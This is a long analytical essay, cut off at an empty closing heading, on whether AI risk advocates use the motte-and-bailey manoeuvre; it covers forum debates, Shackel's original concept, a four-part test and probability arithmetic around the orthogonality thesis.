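# The motte-and-bailey charge against popular AI risk messaging

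## What the critics allege, and where they have alleged it

Critics make the motte-and-bailey charge against people who warn the public about artificial intelligence. They allege that a speaker wants listeners to believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or that governments must stop its development. When somebody objects, the speaker retreats to the much safer claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which hardly anyone wants to deny. Once the objector agrees, the speaker carries on as if the agreement covered the bolder claims as well. The name comes from a type of medieval castle with a strong tower on a mound (the motte) and a pleasanter but exposed courtyard (the bailey).

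The charge is about how people argue, so evidence about how dangerous AI is doesn't settle it. A speaker who turns out to be right about everything could still be guilty of it, while one who is badly wrong but has said the same thing from the start would not be.

The best-known targets of the charge are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue broadly that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Other targets are the organisations that collect signatures for short public warnings, and a much larger number of people who post about AI risk online. Much of the dispute takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users write about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how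 to do the most good with limited resources.

### The claims and how they come apart

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, though writers disagree about how far. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* requires only that the system be generally better than people at almost any cognitive task, while *The Problem*, an essay that presents the danger as extreme, uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including military ones.

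Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, has complained that the word covers very different targets, from an AI that obeys basic moral norms to one that shares a person's values exactly.

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These numbers need careful reading. *The Problem* quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He would tell governments that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The two figures may be compatible, since only the first has a time limit and explicitly refers to extinction.

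With those words in place, the charge involves three claims. The example sentences are illustrations, not quotations.

- The modest claim is that advanced AI could pose serious risks, possibly including extinction. "A machine much cleverer than we are might do us terrible harm."
- The strong claim is that disaster is likely or nearly certain unless the present course changes. "If the companies carry on like this, AI will probably kill us all."
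- The policy claim is that drastic measures, such as a halt or an international ban on building superintelligence, are justified now. "Governments should outlaw this everywhere, this year."

Anything likely is also possible, so anyone who accepts the strong claim has to accept the modest one, but the reverse doesn't hold. This makes the modest claim a convenient retreat, because the speaker gives up nothing by asserting it and a listener who accepts it concedes very little.

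The policy claim depends on factors that are not part of the other two claims. Let p be the probability of disaster if nothing changes, q the probability after a halt, L the loss from a disaster, and C everything given up for the halt, including the benefits of AI. On a simple expected-value view, the halt is worthwhile when (p − q) × L > C. The modest claim is that p is not negligible, and the strong claim is that p is high, say above one half. Neither implies anything about q or C.

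Suppose one person puts p at 5% and thinks a treaty would reduce it to 1%. Another puts p at 90% but expects governments to cheat, and thinks the treaty would reduce it only to 88%. The first expects the treaty to remove four percentage points of risk, and the second expects it to remove two. If they agree about L and C, the first has the better reason to support the treaty. A high p does leave more room for improvement, so the strong claim matters a great deal to the policy question, but it can't settle that question on its own.

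Real people hold these mixed positions. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a 2023 EA Forum post, gives AI a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, but is "weakly against" a ban on large training runs that others had recently proposed. It complains that people treat "X is a big problem" as nearly the same statement as "the government should probably ban X", and offers alcoholism as a counterexample, calling it a big problem but opposing a return to Prohibition. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for risk for a general audience, but finds the book's thesis unpersuasive and its recommendations poor. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by segyges, rejects both the arguments for doom and the arguments for a pause, but favours safety evaluations and criteria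 for releasing models.

Someone can also accept the modest claim and the policy claim without the strong one, as the person with a p of 5% does in the invented case. Newport doesn't believe in superintelligence at all, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he advocates intervention against the AI laboratories because he thinks pursuing it leads them into reckless experiments. His argument doesn't depend on the idea that everyone is about to die, though his position is only close to the policy claim, since intervention could mean much less than a ban.

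### Forum posts, a tweet and a book

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, posted on the EA Forum in 2022, is an early and detailed version of the charge. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The author accused AI advocates within effective altruism of sliding from that claim about what is possible to the claim that AI has a substantial chance of being hostile, and sometimes to the claim that it almost certainly will be. The author blames confusion, encouraged by careless wording in the founding papers, and explicitly doubts that anyone intended to mislead.

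The phrase "motte-and-bailey" came up in 2023 in discussion of the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to an EA Forum post about the debate, all four debaters and the moderator kept switching from the size of the risk to the merits of various policies, apparently without noticing. A commenter described motte-and-bailey as inconsistency about which parts of a question to take as given. If the post is right, both sides blurred the line between the modest claim and the policy claim, perhaps simply out of confusion.

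The charge closest to the textbook accusation dates from May 2025. *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) had pointed LessWrong readers to a George Eliot chapter whose narrator fears that machines will supersede humanity. A commenter whom others in the thread call Matthew, almost certainly Barnett, replied that there was "a motte-and-bailey worth unpacking". He accepted that advanced AI might be risky, but said that the claim that doom is likely needs much stronger evidence. Also in 2025, *Levels of Doom* applied the same terms both to people who worry about extinction but frame their case around the broader category of existential risk, and to people who hope that AI will succeed humanity but talk in public about abundance.

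The fullest statement of the worry appeared in late October 2025, from someone who shares the alarm about AI risk. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post apparently by the user Raemon, raises the concern about both the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Superintelligence Statement, a public call against building superintelligence. The post quotes a tweet by the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who called the statement a prelude to a demand for global institutions with a monopoly over the technology, and objected to "a false appearance of consensus". Ball's tweet, as quoted, doesn't contain the phrase "motte and bailey", which the post supplies. The post calls his concern reasonable, but adds that MIRI is mostly innocent because it tends to state its drastic proposals openly.

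One reader went further in the comments on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* and defended "some mild motte-and-bailey" as part of the wisest path for AI safety advocacy. The charge normally depends on guesses about a speaker's intentions, but here a supporter of the cause recommends the tactic by name. Still, one forum comment from someone who speaks for no organisation doesn't establish the strategy of a whole movement.

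The critics who have made the charge disagree about how dangerous AI is. Barnett and the 2022 post question high estimates of the risk, while the October 2025 post says we are "pretty likely to die" unless politics changes a lot.

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have mostly raised objections other than the motte-and-bailey charge. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, which is friendly to AI safety as a cause, mainly objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. Kraus (2025) states his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. These objections all target a bold claim that the book makes openly, and a critic can press them without alleging a retreat to a weaker claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes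 the openness as deliberate, because MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious phrasing and might respond to an unambiguous case, whereas other advocates prefer a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with academia, industry and government.

### Outside the forums

The phrase is rare outside these sites. I have found no clear example of anyone using it against AI risk advocates in newspapers, legislative hearings or the 2026 debate over slowing AI development, though a full search of newspaper archives might well turn up a few. I am guessing, but one likely reason is that the term takes a paragraph to explain, and critics addressing a general audience can use shorter words.

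The most common of those words is alarmism. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that claims about AI developers playing God are misleading. At a Canadian parliamentary committee in December 2025, the MP Luc Thériault passed on an objection for witnesses from the AI company Conjecture to answer, telling them that "some people would say that this is alarmist rhetoric" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* uses the phrase "terrifying fantasy". Critics can accuse someone of alarmism for exaggerating a risk, even if that person never retreats to a weaker claim.

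Academics have discussed equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, which is closer to the motte-and-bailey charge. In a 2026 conference paper, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that terms such as "alignment" and "agent" combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader everyday one, which they call "strategic polysemy". The abstract appears in Language Log's post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames the field's long habit of bold prediction partly on the fuzziness of its core assumptions. The polysemy paper covers talk about AI in general, including hype. Grba's is aimed more directly at people who warn of extinction, since he lists existential risk studies and effective altruism among his subjects.

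Accusations of bait and switch concern the step from warning about AI to setting policy. A reader commenting at Human Progress objected to the jump from believing that AI could be dangerous to taking extraordinary measures, but not to the belief itself. *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published in From the New World, makes a much more serious allegation. Its author says that members of several philanthropic foundations promised him they would not fund attempts to restrict research or speech, and that he later found them doing so. This allegation rests on his own account of private conversations.

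Some critics say that the case for doom shifts too much to be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. They have a stake in the matter, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, and they report that critics expect Mechanize's work to destroy the world. Their complaint also weakens the motte-and-bailey charge, because if no single text unites the community, two members who say different things may simply disagree.

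Other accusations are about motives and conduct. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that large AI companies talk up future dangers to fend off regulation. He contrasts this with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which cast doubt on the evidence against their product by calling for more research. An obvious difficulty with his theory is that a public that believed the warnings would have good reason to shut the companies down. Salon (2024) attacked the investor Jaan Tallinn for warning that the race to build advanced AI could kill everyone while he helped to finance Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. This accuses Tallinn of acting against his own warnings, which he could do while making the same claim to every audience.

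## What makes a set of claims a motte and bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "motte-and-bailey doctrine" in his 2005 paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. It was one of a handful of rhetorical tricks that he thought writers such as Michel Foucault and Richard Rorty used to keep refuted ideas alive. He named each trick so that readers could recognise it.

In his castle comparison, little more than a ditch protects the bailey. The motte is too dark and dank for anyone to live in by choice, and it exists only to make the bailey easier to keep. The defenders retreat to its tower when attackers come in force, then return to the bailey once the attackers give up. The bailey stands for a position that its supporters want to hold but can't defend well, and the motte for a more defensible position that they don't much want.

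The terms are easy to confuse because a "strong" claim about AI is a bold one, and it belongs in the bailey, the part of the castle that is hard to defend. Jamal (2023), in *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, admits to sometimes mixing up how bold a claim is with how easy it is to defend.

Shackel's first detailed example is Foucault on truth. Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", which is startling if "truth" has its ordinary sense. In the same discussion, however, he tells readers to understand truth as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for "truth" throughout the passage, the startling claim (the bailey) becomes a set of rather mundane remarks about social institutions (the motte).

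In a 2014 blog post clarifying the idea, Shackel used a shorter example, the sentence "morality is socially constructed". It sounds like radical cultural relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" means only our beliefs about right and wrong. It is then trivially true in some sense, if only because people acquire many of those beliefs through language, but the sentence sounded exciting because it seemed to assert relativism.

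### Why Shackel calls it a doctrine

Shackel thinks it is a mistake to speak of the motte-and-bailey fallacy, as many people now do, because a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. He also rejects the description "strategic equivocation". The morality example does play on two meanings of one word, but he regards such sentences, which he calls Troll's Truisms, as only one means of setting up a motte and bailey. He accepts that he may have encouraged the confusion by mentioning in his original paper that a motte-and-bailey doctrine could be built from them.

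The distinction matters in the AI case because a speaker can swap between "AI will probably kill everyone" and "AI could kill everyone" without using any word ambiguously. "AI", "kill" and "everyone" have the same senses in both sentences. Shackel also thinks that different people who say they hold the same doctrine can be open to the charge together, which would make no sense if it were a charge against a single argument.

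A motte-and-bailey doctrine allows people to commit the fallacy of offering arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. Shackel gives the crudest form of this fallacy as "Motte, therefore Bailey" and says plenty of people argue this way.

The inference from the motte to the bailey is usually weak. Suppose the bailey B can't be true unless the motte M is true, which is how the strong and modest claims about AI are related. If a listener becomes certain of M, her probability for B should rise to P(B) / P(M). For example, suppose she starts out 95% confident of the modest claim and 20% confident of the strong one. If a speaker removes her last doubts about the modest claim, her confidence in the strong one should rise by only about one percentage point, to 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%.

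If a listener began only 50% confident of the motte, accepting it would raise their confidence in the bailey from 20% to 40%. The motte can therefore be evidence for the bailey to people who doubted the motte. But if hardly anyone denies the motte, getting people to agree with it should move hardly anyone towards the bailey. If an argument for the motte also contains separate evidence about the bailey, the speaker needs to point it out.

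### How the idea spread

In a motte and bailey, according to *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014), somebody makes a bold statement, and when challenged, falls back on an obvious one, claims to have meant that all along, and calls the challenger silly for objecting. Once the argument is over, they return to the bold statement. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, took up the term in 2014, and Murawski (2020), reporting for RealClearInvestigations, thinks it might otherwise have lain dormant forever.

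Alexander's examples include religion, quack medicine and AI. He writes that some people predict a "singularity" with certainty, on the grounds that the word just means a time when technology is so different that nobody can imagine it. The rest of the time, they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, and which needs a lot more evidence. The example is eight years older than the EA Forum post on the orthogonality thesis, but in it Alexander criticizes overconfidence that the singularity will come and doesn't mention whether it would be dangerous.

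He blames the success of the manoeuvre on a habit of debating "vague clouds of ideas" instead of specific propositions. A discussion of whether a quack remedy cures cancer can easily turn into one about whether quackery is okay, and then the comfort that a placebo gives seems like a relevant reply. The question "Is AI dangerous?" is similarly vague. It covers everything from a faulty medical chatbot to human extinction, so a speaker can take a yes to mean almost anything.

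Philosophers of science had already described much the same behaviour. *Here be Dragons*, Boudry's (2011) dissertation on pseudoscience, describes how theories survive evidence against them, using an account he developed with his supervisor, Johan Braeckman. One way is what he calls a deflationary revision. A theory looks specific and exciting at first, but when it runs into trouble, its defenders shrink it into something trivial or uninteresting. Boudry equates this with Shackel's retreat to the motte.

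Boudry's clearest example is Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a biological system irreducibly complex if it stops working when it loses any one of its parts. He argues that natural selection can't have produced such systems, because any precursor that lacked a part wouldn't have worked. Boudry answers that evolution often takes indirect routes and reuses systems that used to do something else. According to Boudry, Behe responds to this objection by falling back on the defensible but uninteresting observation that some systems do stop working when parts go missing. Boudry says Behe then goes on using the concept as though it were a major problem for evolutionary theory.

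That last step is essential. A group that replaces a failed prediction with a weaker one and sticks to it may have made a poor excuse, but it hasn't gone back to the bailey. André Kukla, whom Boudry quotes, names the moves in each direction. In a "switcheroo", someone argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and from then on pretends to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", someone puts forward the strong version, gets into trouble, and pretends to have meant the weak one all along. Kukla points out that one can alternate between them indefinitely.

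Boudry also distinguishes defences that supporters add to rescue a theory from defences built into the theory itself. He counts Behe's as built in, because the definition of irreducible complexity is itself ambiguous. The strong claim about AI does not seem to have a comparable built-in defence, since a person can argue that disaster is likely without ever mentioning the modest claim. So where the charge holds against people who warn about AI, it should be a charge against how particular people argue.

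### Two objections

*Commentary on Shackel* (Harris 2003), an early reply to a conference paper that Shackel gave two years before his better-known article, makes the same accusation against Shackel himself. In a passage that Jamal quotes, Harris says that Shackel "is just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists, because he keeps retreating to a siege engine of his own. Jamal takes this to be a complaint about charity. The critic may have misread the other person as holding the bailey, and then accused them of running away from a position they never held.

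A motte and bailey can look just like a straw man, because in both a critic attacks a bold claim and the speaker protests that they meant something milder. According to Jamal, the difference is who changed the claim. The speaker in a motte and bailey has retreated from a bold claim to a safe one, whereas a straw man is a critic's exaggeration of a safe claim. Alexander adds the "weak man", a real but unrepresentatively stupid opponent whom a critic picks because he is easy to beat. He predicts that people who know both terms will end up accusing each other, one side of weak-manning and the other of motte-and-baileying.

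Harris's objection works against careless accusations, but it is weak against a critic who can quote the bold claim from before the challenge. Murawski makes a careless accusation when he writes that activists demanded the defunding of the police, softened this to reform when critics objected, and then returned to calling for abolition. He names no activist who did all three, so a reader can't tell whether anyone retreated or whether some activists were more radical than others. Such carelessness is less excusable than it used to be. Andrew Aberdein, a philosopher whom Murawski interviewed, remarks that most informal argument used to be spoken and left no record, whereas social media posts stay online and searchable.

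The other objection is to Shackel's statement that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. Most serious positions have a secure core with bolder conjectures around it, and people would never explore a subject if they asserted only the core. Someone might be sure that advanced AI could be dangerous, fairly confident that present methods won't control it, and inclined to think that disaster is likely. There is nothing wrong with holding all three claims at these different levels of confidence. Who defends the position also matters, since one supporter may have a good answer to an objection that makes another retreat to the motte.

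I think this objection is right and usefully narrows the charge. It is normal to hold both a claim that is easy to defend (the motte) and one that is hard to defend (the bailey). The fault is what Shackel himself calls "systematic vacillation" between them when arguing. A critic therefore has to show that someone switches between the two claims, not just that they believe both.

### A four-part test

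None of these writers provides a checklist, but their accounts and the objections to them support one. A speaker is using a motte and bailey if all of the following are true:

1. There are two distinct claims, and the safer one doesn't establish the bolder one.
2. The speaker relies on the bolder claim, either by asserting it or by drawing a conclusion that needs it.
3. When somebody challenges the bolder claim, the speaker answers with the safer one as if that met the challenge.
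4. The speaker then goes back to relying on the bolder claim without any new argument for it.

This invented conversation has all four. Nora tells her brother Omar over dinner that AI will probably kill everyone within twenty years, and that he is a fool to keep paying into his pension. Omar asks why she says "probably". "All I'm saying is that a machine much cleverer than us could be dangerous," says Nora. "You don't deny that, do you?" Omar doesn't, so Nora tells him to cancel the pension.

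Her advice about the pension depends on the bolder claim, since a small chance of disaster is a poor reason to stop saving for old age. When Omar asked whether disaster was probable, she answered that it could happen. She then repeated the advice, though Omar had only agreed to something he already believed.

Nora could answer Omar's question without using a motte and bailey. She might say, "Fair enough, I can't back up 'probably'. I'd say one chance in ten. Keep the pension." This is a concession, because she has given up both the bolder claim and the advice that rested on it. Or she might defend the bolder claim by saying, "I do mean probably. The companies are trying to build something cleverer than us, nobody knows how to control it, and I don't think they'll stop in time." Omar may find this unconvincing, but he now has an argument for the bolder claim and can say what is wrong with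 it.

"All I'm saying is that it could be dangerous" would instead be a clarification if Nora had only ever said that AI might kill everyone and Omar had misheard her, because it would accurately report her view. The same sentence can be a retreat, a concession or a clarification, and a critic can't tell which from the wording alone. The critic has to look at what the speaker said before the challenge to recognise a clarification, and at what the speaker says afterwards to recognise a concession.

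The second of these can take a while. Suppose Nora concedes the point on Monday, and on Friday she tells a neighbour to cancel his pension because AI will probably kill everyone. If she can name a new argument she came across in the meantime, she has changed her mind again. Otherwise, her concession turned out to be a retreat, even if she meant it sincerely.

The fourth part, that Shackel's motte is dull and nobody wants it for its own sake, is the easiest to forget and is especially important in the AI case. The modest claim about AI, that a new technology might kill everyone, is alarming in itself, and a speaker who persuades an audience of it could be content to stop there. Falling back on that claim is therefore weaker evidence of a manoeuvre than falling back on one of Foucault's redefinitions would be.

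A critic should also allow people to argue in stages. It is reasonable to get agreement that a disaster is possible before arguing that it is likely, just as a prosecutor might first establish that the accused was in the building. This is a problem only if the speaker never argues that the disaster is likely but acts as though they had.

My test does not require intent, although Shackel writes of dishonest devices and Christopher Anadale, a philosopher who teaches the concept, calls the move "obviously a planned maneuver" in a lecture that Murawski quotes. A muddled speaker can go through all four steps without planning to and leave the listener just as badly informed. Proving that someone did it on purpose takes further evidence, such as a private message that recommends the tactic. A single case, such as the dinner, is also not enough to establish a motte-and-bailey doctrine, because a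 critic would have to show that people sustain the bolder claim by making the move repeatedly.

### What a proven charge leaves open

Even if a critic proves all four parts against Nora, her claim that AI is about to kill everyone might still be true. The critic has shown that Nora didn't defend the claim when asked, but someone better informed might have defended it well.

Shackel's own paper illustrates the point, despite his remark about fatal diagnoses. He shows how Foucault can move between two readings of "truth", and argues separately that the bold reading is false. He starts with the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that any theory of truth must respect, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. He then supposes, on Foucault's behalf, that a sentence is true if and only if society has manufactured the belief it expresses. In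 Ptolemy's time society had manufactured the belief that the sun goes round the earth. On this theory, "the sun goes round the earth" was therefore true, so the sun really did go round the earth, which is absurd. If this argument were mistaken, the bold theory might still be true, but shifting between the two readings would be just as objectionable.

A proven charge can still be some evidence against the bailey. If the people who know most about a claim retreat whenever anyone questions it, a listener may reasonably suspect that they have no better argument for it. A leading researcher who can't say why disaster is likely gives more reason for doubt than Nora does, because Nora may never have heard the best arguments. In either case, anyone who came to believe the bailey only because of arguments for the motte should go back to roughly what they thought before.

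## From "disaster is possible" to "disaster is likely"

Matthew, who made the charge on LessWrong in May 2025, wanted to know what people rely on when they say that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. In the comments on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, he argued that if George Eliot could see the danger in 1879, the case for doom can't depend deeply on how today's AI works, even though supporters often present that case as technical.

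The narrator of Eliot's chapter already jumps from "possible" to "certain". He starts by asking how anyone can be sure that machines won't one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves. Soon he imagines that they do, and concludes that natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". When his friend Trost demands to know whose premises these are, he replies, "Nobody really holds them".

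One commenter who disagreed with Matthew brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who thought people could build flying machines although he didn't fully understand aerodynamics. Nobody would infer from this that the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane had nothing to do with aerodynamics. The commenter considered the idea that something smarter than humans might displace them simple and old, and said technical knowledge helps people decide how probable it is. Matthew answered that the simple idea is about whether displacement is possible, but he was asking how probable it is.

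The two commenters disagreed less than it seemed. Matthew took belief in doom to mean believing that doom is "more likely than not", and the other commenter didn't believe that. The other commenter thought arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a probability of doom above 5%, but not above 50%.

Matthew made his motte-and-bailey charge after someone else called it a compelling argument that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous. "Seems dangerous" could mean that disaster might happen or that it probably will. Matthew considered the first claim comparable to saying that aliens or large-scale human cloning might be dangerous, and he wanted evidence for the second.

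The commenter replied that "technical" is a red herring. They said that when someone warns of a flood, their knowledge of hydrodynamics matters less than whether they know where the water is coming from and how the land lies. This is a fair answer to a demand for technical evidence, since a villager who has just watched the dam burst needs no physics to have an excellent reason to expect a flood. But the fact that rivers can flood doesn't show that a flood is likely. The commenter added that many other arguments justify more confident concern but named none, so Matthew still didn't know why doom was supposed to be likely.

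His charge also had a gap. When someone asked him for specific people or statements, he protested that readers were being uncharitable. Later in the thread he quoted the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which makes the strong claim without hedging. But the quote doesn't show them retreating to the modest claim when challenged, which a motte and bailey requires.

Another commenter said that nobody needs to know how a poison works to avoid drinking from a bottle marked "poison". The same person accused Matthew of demanding rigour from only one side, since nobody can predict from a technical understanding of AI that the companies' products will be safe either. When Barnett and colleagues complained later that year about unfalsifiable stories of doom, a reader on the EA Forum objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts.

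A confident prediction of safety needs support. But if neither side can support a confident prediction, people should be uncertain, and they shouldn't say that disaster is nearly inevitable. The poison bottle is also an odd comparison, because whoever wrote the label presumably knew what was inside, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

### The arithmetic

A disaster can't happen unless it is possible, so its probability is the product of two factors:

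P(disaster) = P(disaster is possible) × P(disaster, given that it is possible)

"Possible" here means that nothing in physics or in the nature of intelligence rules the disaster out. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that an AI disaster is possible, and thinks that if it is possible, it has a 5% chance of happening. Her overall probability is 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%. If an advocate removes all her doubt about whether it is possible, her overall probability rises to 5%.

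The total can never exceed the second factor. To convince this listener that disaster is more likely than not, the advocate has to raise the listener's estimate of the second factor from 5% to above 50%, however persuasive the advocate was earlier in the evening.

A different listener might learn much more from the same evening. Suppose he is 90% sure a disaster is impossible, because he thinks any sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be kind. If he is wrong about that, he thinks disaster has a 30% chance. His overall probability starts at 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, and a convincing proof that intelligent machines could be unkind raises it to 30%. The advocate can fairly claim to have changed the listener's mind about the size of the risk by proving only that disaster is possible, because the listener already believed that, if it were possible, it would have a 30% chance.

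Garrett Baker, who argued with Matthew at length, divided the probability differently, separating the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) arrives soon from the chance of doom if it does. In an invented example, someone might have thought for decades that AGI would bring an 80% chance of doom. If improving test scores raise their probability of AGI within ten years from 10% to 60%, their probability of doom from AGI in that period rises from 8% to 48%. Facts about modern AI caused the whole increase, but the argument behind the 80% could still be an old philosophical one.

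Matthew objected that earlier arrival isn't in itself a reason to expect doom, because it was always reasonable to expect AGI eventually. He is right if the question is whether doom ever happens, unless early arrival is more dangerous, for example because it leaves less time to prepare. Baker is right that earlier arrival makes doom within a fixed period more likely. Neither point explains where a figure like 80% comes from.

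Evidence that a disaster is possible sometimes also raises the second factor. Suppose a homeowner thinks her front-door lock can probably be picked, and that if it can, there is a 5% chance a burglar will pick it. A mathematician then proves that some sequence of movements opens every lock of this type. She is now certain that the lock can be picked, but she has learned nothing about how hard it is, so the 5% stays the same. If instead her neighbour's twelve-year-old opens the lock in ten seconds with a hairpin, she also learns that picking it is easy, so the 5% goes up.

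Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Suppose that, among locks that can be picked, the share a child could pick with a hairpin is four times as large for locks that burglars go on to pick as for locks they don't. The demonstration then multiplies the homeowner's odds of 1 to 19 by four, giving 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the shares had been equal, the probability would have stayed at 5%. An argument about AI can raise the second factor only if, like the hairpin demonstration, it gives some information about how easily or how often things go wrong.

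### The orthogonality thesis

The best-documented confusion of the two factors concerns the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in a paper that argued against assuming a clever machine would share human motives. Humans may care about in-group loyalty and reputation because their intelligence evolved in a social species, but an artificial mind needn't care about either.

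In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper distinguishes this claim from two bolder ones. The motte is the thesis itself, which implies only that AI will not necessarily be friendly. The inner bailey, as Cooper calls it, is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and that caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be. Cooper finds this plausible but says it needs its own evidence.

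The outer bailey is that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely independent, so you can't infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. If only a tiny fraction of possible motivations is compatible with human existence, it seems to follow that AI is almost certain to be incompatible with it. The strong claim about disaster lies between Cooper's two baileys, since a "substantial chance" can be well under one half, while the outer bailey suggests near certainty.

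Cooper's objection to the wording of the early papers starts with the name of the thesis. "Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, but in statistics it often means "uncorrelated", which is the outer bailey. Stuart Armstrong's later paper defending the thesis has a similar ambiguity. Armstrong wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Cooper thinks he meant that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but that readers will naturally take him to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

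"Disaster is possible" and "disaster is likely" are very different claims. Being Norwegian rules out very few jobs, so a Norwegian could be a camel herder, but they are much more likely to work in a fishery.

Cooper also says Armstrong chose an easy opponent by arguing only against the view that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect most superintelligences to have fairly similar motivations, as most humans do. Cooper gives several ways this might happen, the most important being that friendly AI might turn out to be about as easy to build as any other kind. Most AI would then probably be friendly, because the vast majority of developers want it to be. Cooper doesn't say how likely this is, but argues that showing unfriendly AI is possible isn't enough to dismiss it.

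Some defenders of the thesis are clear about its limits. Yudkowsky has described it as a statement about which designs are possible, not about whether a researcher would want to build a nice AI or one that makes paperclips (the standard example of a powerful system with a pointless goal). He also defends a stronger form, in which an agent with such a goal needn't be any more complicated or unstable than the goal requires. Even this form is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and doesn't address how likely the companies now training AI are to build it.

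### How good is Cooper's evidence?

Cooper decided to write the post after several conversations within effective altruism. When Cooper expressed doubts about the level of risk from AI, people replied with a paraphrase of Bostrom's remark that intelligence and motivation are like "a pair of orthogonal axes on a graph". This is close to the third part of the test for a motte and bailey, because Cooper questioned how likely disaster was and they answered only that it was possible. If the conversations went as Cooper remembers them, they are the best evidence in the post, but Cooper doesn't name the speakers or quote what they said before and after.

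The written quotations, which Cooper added in an edit, are easier to check. A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues, which compares work on AI safety with preparing food supplies for a global catastrophe, describes "the goals of the intelligence" as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. Of the three quotations, this is the clearest example of a writer citing the thesis for more than it establishes. But "arbitrary" could mean either that any goal is possible or that all goals are equally likely.

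The second comes from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which says of a superintelligent agent that "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims". But MacAskill is describing a scenario he associates with Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, and Cooper admits to not remembering whether Bostrom makes the claim himself. The sentence is also weaker than it sounds, because an AI could have different aims from humanity's, as a cat does, without threatening human survival.

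Cooper attributes the third quotation to Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. In it, the writer asks why anyone should expect an AI's goals to be human-friendly when the space of possible goals is so large. The sentence appears word for word in a comment by RobertM, who describes himself as a LessWrong developer and administrator, so Cooper seems to have mixed up two Roberts. The mistake doesn't affect whether the sentence is an example of the outer bailey, but the example is less prominent than Cooper suggests.

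Cooper also ran two small polls on what the thesis means. In the first, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Somebody then pointed out that respondents might have read "no relationship" as "neither strictly implies the other", which is the motte. In the second poll, which Cooper worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options that describe theoretical possibility. But somebody had commented early on that "no statistical relationship" was clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing that option.

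At face value, 88% of the first group gave the bold reading and at most 23% of the second group did. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, even in groups this small, so the wording or the early comment must have greatly affected the answers. Cooper estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean independence. Such a wide range is sensible because the polls settled very little.

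Even better polls wouldn't have shown a motte and bailey, because someone who sincerely thinks that the thesis means independence, and says so, is mistaken about a definition. Cooper would need examples of people who switch between independence and possibility as they argue. In another LessWrong thread, a critic complained that people keep answering "but orthogonality thesis!" whenever anyone suggests that an AI might develop complex and interesting goals, but he couldn't give a specific example. The person he was arguing with sensibly advised him to write a couple down next time, and to call the bolder claim "empirical orthogonality" to distinguish it from the weaker one.

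### Counting possible goals

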